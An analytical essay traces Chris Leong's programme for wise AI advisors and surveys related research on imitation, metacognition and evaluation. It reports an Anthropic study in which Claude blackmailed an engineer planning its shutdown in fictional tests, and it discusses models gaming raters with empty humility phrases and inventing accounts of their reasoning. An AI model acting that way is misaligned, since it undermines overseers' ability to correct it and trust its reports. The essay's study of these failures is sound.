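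*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from richer data. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. In the 2026 revision of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used the interviews and surveys to predict participants' answers to a standard social survey and was right 72.8% of the time. With only demographic details, it was right 60.4% of the time, about as often as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the model came fairly close to the practical limit.

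A smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned did slightly better, at 75.2%, though it had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. The extra data improved predictions of attitudes and personality, but not of choices in games played for real money. This makes the result less useful to Leong, who needs to copy how people judge a situation and decide.

These participants were ordinary adults, and most of the copies relied on information in a prompt. Leong's plan would use much more material per person and train a separate model for each, so it might work better, particularly with volunteers who correct their own copies. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found that an ordinary model tended to advise everyone in the same "Healer" style. Encouragingly, fine-tuning on advice written by people widened the range of styles in three families of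 models, though this doesn't necessarily mean the advice reflected a wider range of judgement.

### Training on advice directly

Some evidence for the direct approach comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests. The team first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

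A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, improved Claude's own conduct just as much. This took 3 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), whereas the dilemmas resembling the test had needed about 85 million. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure. It asks why an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, suggests automating small, reversible steps while people approve the larger ones, and asks whether the approval process could be faster. This advice is very close to what Leong wants from an advisor.

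In Leong's terms, the method combines the direct and principled approaches. Claude wrote the example answers, then revised them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. A written account of good conduct can therefore be very useful without being a complete theory of wisdom, so the principled approach looks more practical than Leong suggests in his notes.

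One of the team's failures supports his distrust of ratings. When they used the model that scores answers during RLHF to select example answers, the result was even worse than the 15% they got by just removing examples of bad behaviour. They concluded that the scoring model was a poor guide to how an AI should behave in such situations.

Kutasov and colleagues measured how Claude behaved, and did not test whether people who took its advice made better decisions. Most of their experiments also trained Claude to reproduce written answers, which puts much less pressure on a model to fool its judges than training it to maximise a score for wisdom. They report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same dilemmas with suitable rewards, but Leong worries about cases where the judges can't tell which answers deserve the reward.

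## From one training method to a research field, November 2024 to 2026

Eleven days after linking to his wisdom-explosion notes on LessWrong, Leong posted a summary of *Imagining and building wise machines*. Its eleven authors include the psychologists Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The summary drew eight comments, while the notes had drawn none. Leong hoped the paper would be a landmark that turned artificial wisdom into a subfield of machine learning.

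### Choosing between strategies

The journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published a revised version in 2026. In it, Johnson and colleagues define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, those that analysis alone can't settle. Sometimes the goals have no common scale, as when the woman choosing a care home weighs her father's safety against his independence. Sometimes nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the decision will change what the person wants.

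People deal with such problems using "object-level" strategies that suggest an answer, such as rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal tools like risk scores. But these strategies often conflict, as when "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" give opposite advice. People therefore need metacognition to get missing information, choose between strategies and reject absurd results. In one of the paper's examples, Daphne, a leading cardiologist, realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether his experience applies to such an unusual case, and accepts his view.

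Johnson and colleagues think current AI is weakest at this kind of metacognition. Language models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. In the 2024 version, Johnson and colleagues blamed AI's shortcomings on "one overarching failure", a lack of wisdom. In the more measured 2026 version, they grant that models have rudimentary metacognition, and mention that simply asking a model "could you be wrong?" can lead it to bring up possible errors and biases.

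The paper's main criticism of ordinary training is that it rewards a model's output but not the reasoning behind it. A model could learn to make a wise person's decisions without learning how that person reaches them. Leong's imitation learning has the same problem, though having volunteers write out their reasoning, as he wanted, would help.

Johnson and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers could first train a model to recognise when a situation calls for a strategy such as intellectual humility, and then train it to act humbly. Or they could ask for a strategy and an answer together, and reward the model only if both are right. In the woman's case, the model might have to recognise that it needs the view of somebody who knows her father well, and then suggest calling her brother. If it professed humility but still picked a care home, it would get no reward. If training alone isn't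 enough, developers may have to change how the models are built. One speculative idea is a checkpoint that stops a model when its confidence falls too low and makes it try again or seek outside verification.

Johnson and colleagues would base their tests on the way psychologists measure wise reasoning in people. A participant reads about a dilemma and reflects on what to do next, and raters score the reflection against criteria they set beforehand. AI systems would get new and detailed dilemmas, so that they couldn't rely on memorised answers. Some would be dilemmas an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. Johnson and colleagues call benchmarks "a crucial start" but see no substitute for real-world experience, so they want society to adopt such systems slowly.

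### Faked reasoning and bad goals

Leong worried that a model could learn shallow metacognition that is just good enough to satisfy the raters. For example, if raters reward the phrase "I may be wrong about this", a model can add it to every answer without getting any better at knowing when it is wrong. Johnson and colleagues concede that an answer may please a judge for the wrong reasons, and they cite evidence that models make up explanations of their own reasoning. Rewarding the strategy and the answer together doesn't solve the problem, because the model writes both.

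Calibration tests are harder to fake because they compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, so expressing unwarranted doubt lowers its score. But they need questions with known answers, and a decision about a father's care has no known answer.

Leong's other main disagreement with Johnson and colleagues was about goals. They suggest that wise machines might be less dangerous because people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. Leong was sceptical because he accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with more or less any goal, and he saw no reason why wisdom would be different. He allowed that making a model wiser might also improve its alignment somewhat.

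The 2026 version suggests one possible reason why wisdom and concern for others go together. For somebody who deals with the same people repeatedly, or has a reputation to protect, serving the common good may also be the best way to serve their own interests. If that is the explanation, it supports Leong, because an AI system powerful enough to do without anyone's cooperation would not have this selfish reason to serve the common good.

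Seth Herd criticised the paper in the comments on Leong's summary. The 2024 version had suggested that safe AI may depend at least as much on constraining AI within human institutions as on aligning its goals. Herd thought this made sense for weak systems but was "a fool's errand" for superhuman ones, and he didn't expect a long time to pass between the two. He preferred making instruction-following the central goal of the first very capable systems.

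Another commenter wondered whether evaluators overestimate people, while giving AI less guidance, training and feedback than a person would get. Anyone who builds a wisdom benchmark should therefore have people take the same test under similar conditions, because otherwise a low AI score might only mean that the test is hard.

Although the paper is mostly about AI that acts directly, Grossmann told Leong that he liked the idea of wise advisors and that the paper didn't argue against it. The 2026 version is closer to Leong's view. It predicts that in the medium term AI will remain a "collaborative tool" that supports human wisdom, which is odd because it also says AI systems increasingly act as agents. It also raises the question of whether people would become less wise if they left their metacognition to machines, which is particularly awkward for Leong because his safety argument relies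 on people continuing to check the advice.

### The AI Safety Camp project

AI Safety Camp is an online programme in which small teams work on research projects for three months. For its January to April 2025 edition, Leong proposed "Wise AI Advisers via Imitation Learning". He complained of "learned helplessness" about training wise AI and said he wanted to "take a sledgehammer to this". He thought developers could do quite well with simple imitation, and that if the resulting advisors made people wiser, those people would provide better training data.

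Leong was open to technical work, conceptual work and writing. Team members could choose their own projects as long as the projects concerned imitation. Other training methods were in scope only as baselines.

His team consisted of Matt Hampton, Chris Cooper and Richard Kroon. According to the camp's summary of results, they explored why AI wisdom was a necessary research direction and proposed next steps. The summary doesn't mention a trained advisor, an experiment or imitation learning. Leong had also dropped imitation learning from the project's name.

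That is far from the sledgehammer, but the team had little time. The camp asked members for at least ten hours a week, so four people would have put in roughly 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person. Another team at the same camp, led by Masaharu Mizumoto, made more progress on data for a similar goal. It generated over 1,000 moral dilemmas and collected people's judgements about how virtuous the choices were, though it hadn't yet trained its model either.

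Leong's project produced an essay by Cooper on why artificial wisdom matters for ordinary technology. Cooper takes wisdom to include reflecting on the goal itself and coping when the old rules don't apply. For example, a driver whose child is in hospital might consider whether the emergency justifies taking a flooded road, while a self-driving car would refuse. He imagines future cars that can make such judgements and discuss them with the passenger. He wants chatbots to be candid without flattering users, to warn them without censoring information, and to say when they are withholding something.

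The essay gives a clearer picture of everyday wise advice than most of Leong's notes, but it explicitly leaves AI safety aside. Cooper imagines that lawmakers might one day license only AI products that are wise enough. A regulator would need a reliable test of wisdom, which nobody on the project had tried to build. Cooper recognises that people may follow even an accurate chatbot blindly, and hopes that wiser advisors would overcome this. Wiser advisors might do so, but only if users listen when told to think for themselves.

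### From imitation to many methods

On 29 May 2025, Leong said that the camp and his conversations with other people had persuaded him that many more kinds of work could be useful. He still found imitation particularly promising, but he thought it would be "arrogant" to believe, without much more investigation, that he had found the one true path, and he now preferred to "let a thousand flowers bloom".

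Money was also easier to find than he had expected. The Future of Life Foundation, for example, was offering $25,000 to $50,000 for a twelve-week fellowship on AI for human reasoning, and listed tools for wise decision-making as a possible topic. Since funders needed less convincing, Leong decided to combine research with field-building, which meant making the case for wise AI, working out how it could do good and identifying the most important projects. He launched *Wise AI Wednesdays*, a series of weekly posts that he hoped would help establish the subfield. He said that people much wiser than him would ultimately have to carry out many of the ideas.

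He also wanted people to work on theory and practice at the same time and to talk to one another. Researchers who wait until the theory is complete can easily overlook a practical problem that ruins the plan. This risk applied to his own project, which had just spent three months almost entirely on theory.

Broadening the programme was reasonable, since no evidence clearly favoured one method. But Leong hadn't shown by testing that imitation was inadequate. The broader programme is also harder to prove wrong because it covers many methods. A failed trial of imitation would have counted heavily against his original plan but would count little against this one.

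### Exploring before measuring

Leong thinks researchers underrate subjective, exploratory work, especially when a field is new. They first need a rough idea of what the field contains, and formal experiments are a slow way to get one because each measures so little. He describes this in terms of bits, the standard units of information. An experiment that only shows which of two advisors scored higher provides at most one bit. Someone who keeps a diary while using an advisor for a month might notice a dozen problems that nobody had thought to test for. In Leong's view, "bandwidth matters more than rigor" at first, and the balance should shift as the field matures.

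He allows for two exceptions. Researchers might do objective work early if it takes few resources, or if they fear that rival schools of thought will form and then ignore the evidence.

Johnson and colleagues would start measuring sooner, because researchers can't compare models without a way to score them. The two approaches are partly compatible, since researchers could use diaries to decide what a benchmark should measure. But an early benchmark might lead everyone to work on whatever is easy to score.

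But a diary is poor evidence of whether advice was any good. The writer may be reporting how wise the advice felt, and a sycophantic advisor will feel very wise. It would help if people wrote down what they intended to do before consulting the advisor, then returned to the decision months later. Even then, some findings require experiments. Anthropic's researchers found that training Claude to give good advice on dilemmas also improved Claude's own conduct, and they could not have learned this from diaries.

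Leong's exceptions may already apply. He and Grossmann disagree about whether wisdom is mainly intuitive, and schools of thought begin with such disagreements. Fine-tuning a small model is also fairly cheap. There is a good case for starting some modest experiments alongside the diaries.

### The June 2025 project list

Leong published a list of potentially useful projects in early June 2025. He had planned to make the case for wise AI advisors first, but brought the list forward so people could use it before applications for the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship closed. He warned that he expected some of the projects to do more harm than good.

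Leong gave field-building especially high priority because a new field is flexible at first and then settles into an orthodoxy. He thought somebody needed to work out which kinds of wisdom to pursue, considering the side effects of each, while people were still open to persuasion. He also thought most people should leave this work alone because it was hard, and missing one consideration could turn a good recommendation into a harmful one. Easier jobs included summarising important papers and checking AI-written reports on artificial wisdom for errors.

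Many of the theoretical questions come from gaps in his 2024 argument, such as whether a wisdom explosion is a coherent idea and when a wise advisor would make a reckless person more responsible. Kroon contributed several, including how to evaluate an AI system for wisdom and whether wisdom is just the absence of "unwisdom". If it is, the subject could become much more manageable, because people who can't agree on the wisest choice for the woman's father may still agree that selling his house before the trial month ends would be foolish.

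The proposed decision sanity-checker, which relies on this idea, would use a language model to catch terrible decisions before anyone acts on them. If the woman were about to sign the contract for the house, it might point out that she can't reverse the sale and doesn't yet know whether her father will stay in the home. Such a warning could be enormously valuable to an official about to approve a dangerous policy.

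Because terrible decisions are rare, most of the checker's warnings could be false alarms. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 decisions are terrible, and the checker flags 4 of them along with 5% of the others. Only 4 of its roughly 54 warnings would be justified. People would probably start to ignore the warnings, so the tool would need to be very selective or concentrate on decisions that can't be undone.

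A tool for crux identification would look for the main reasons people disagree. The woman and her brother might argue for weeks about care homes when they really disagree about whether their father would let a stranger wash him. Once they know that, they can ask him. Leong considers finding the crux much more tractable than working out the right answer. It is also easier to check, because each of them can say whether a different answer to that question would change their mind. The tool will work less well if the brother is really worried about his inheritance and doesn't want to admit it.

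Leong also wanted people to keep journals while using AI advice or trying to train a wise advisor. He would "much rather" have an informal journal of a training attempt than a few extra bits of experimental data. Other ideas included a bot that warns people about social media posts they are likely to regret, and a better interface for important decisions than a simple chatbot.

Leong listed conventional experiments under "less important", along with improving the Wikipedia article on artificial wisdom. He expected experiments to become valuable once the field had to choose between competing schools of thought, and suggested that people who were especially keen on them might work on other areas of AI safety for now. This seems too discouraging, because testing whether a sanity-checker works requires counting its false alarms, and someone good at experiments would be well placed to do that.

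The list attracted little discussion. It had no comments on LessWrong by mid-July, according to Leong's page there. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader praised the sanity-checker and the crux tool and asked whether anyone had started building prototypes. Leong replied that he hadn't yet made a list of existing projects.

### After the list

Leong was a Technical Governance Fellow at the ERA Fellowship in the summer of 2025, with a project called "The Case for Wise AI Advisors". The weekly series soon slowed, at least on the Effective Altruism Forum. After a post on 12 June about the automation of wisdom and philosophy, Leong's next post there with a title mentioning wisdom was "Quotes on AI and wisdom", on 26 November.

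He later shared a reading list on wise AI, apologizing that it was very outdated because he had been busy with other projects. One entry, by fellow prizewinner Ashwin, concerns the Delphi process, in which experts answer questions separately and revise their answers after seeing what the others said. Ashwin proposes that governments let AI take over parts of this work and eventually help them decide which questions to ask. Leong says the article convinced him that it isn't too early to approach governments about wise AI. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber also argues for such advisors and emphasizes reliable, shared methods for finding truth that would help people and governments coordinate.

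After advertising a Sydney AI safety fellowship for early 2026, Leong mostly posted notes for the AI safety courses he teaches. In comments on LessWrong, he wrote that he was "drifting away from this community", though he later thought short posts might still be worthwhile. One short post applied his exploratory approach to decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. He suggested working quickly through many lines of argument, then concentrating on where they diverge, instead of trying to perfect a single argument from the start.

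He had also come to worry that research on wisdom might speed up AI, which would be a good reason to hesitate before recruiting people for it. In another recent comment, Leong wrote that he had spent years on community building because alignment felt hard, but had realised that even good community building "doesn't remove the need to place bets" on what a solution will look like. Organisers of a field around wise AI also have to place bets, since they must decide which projects should get people and money first.
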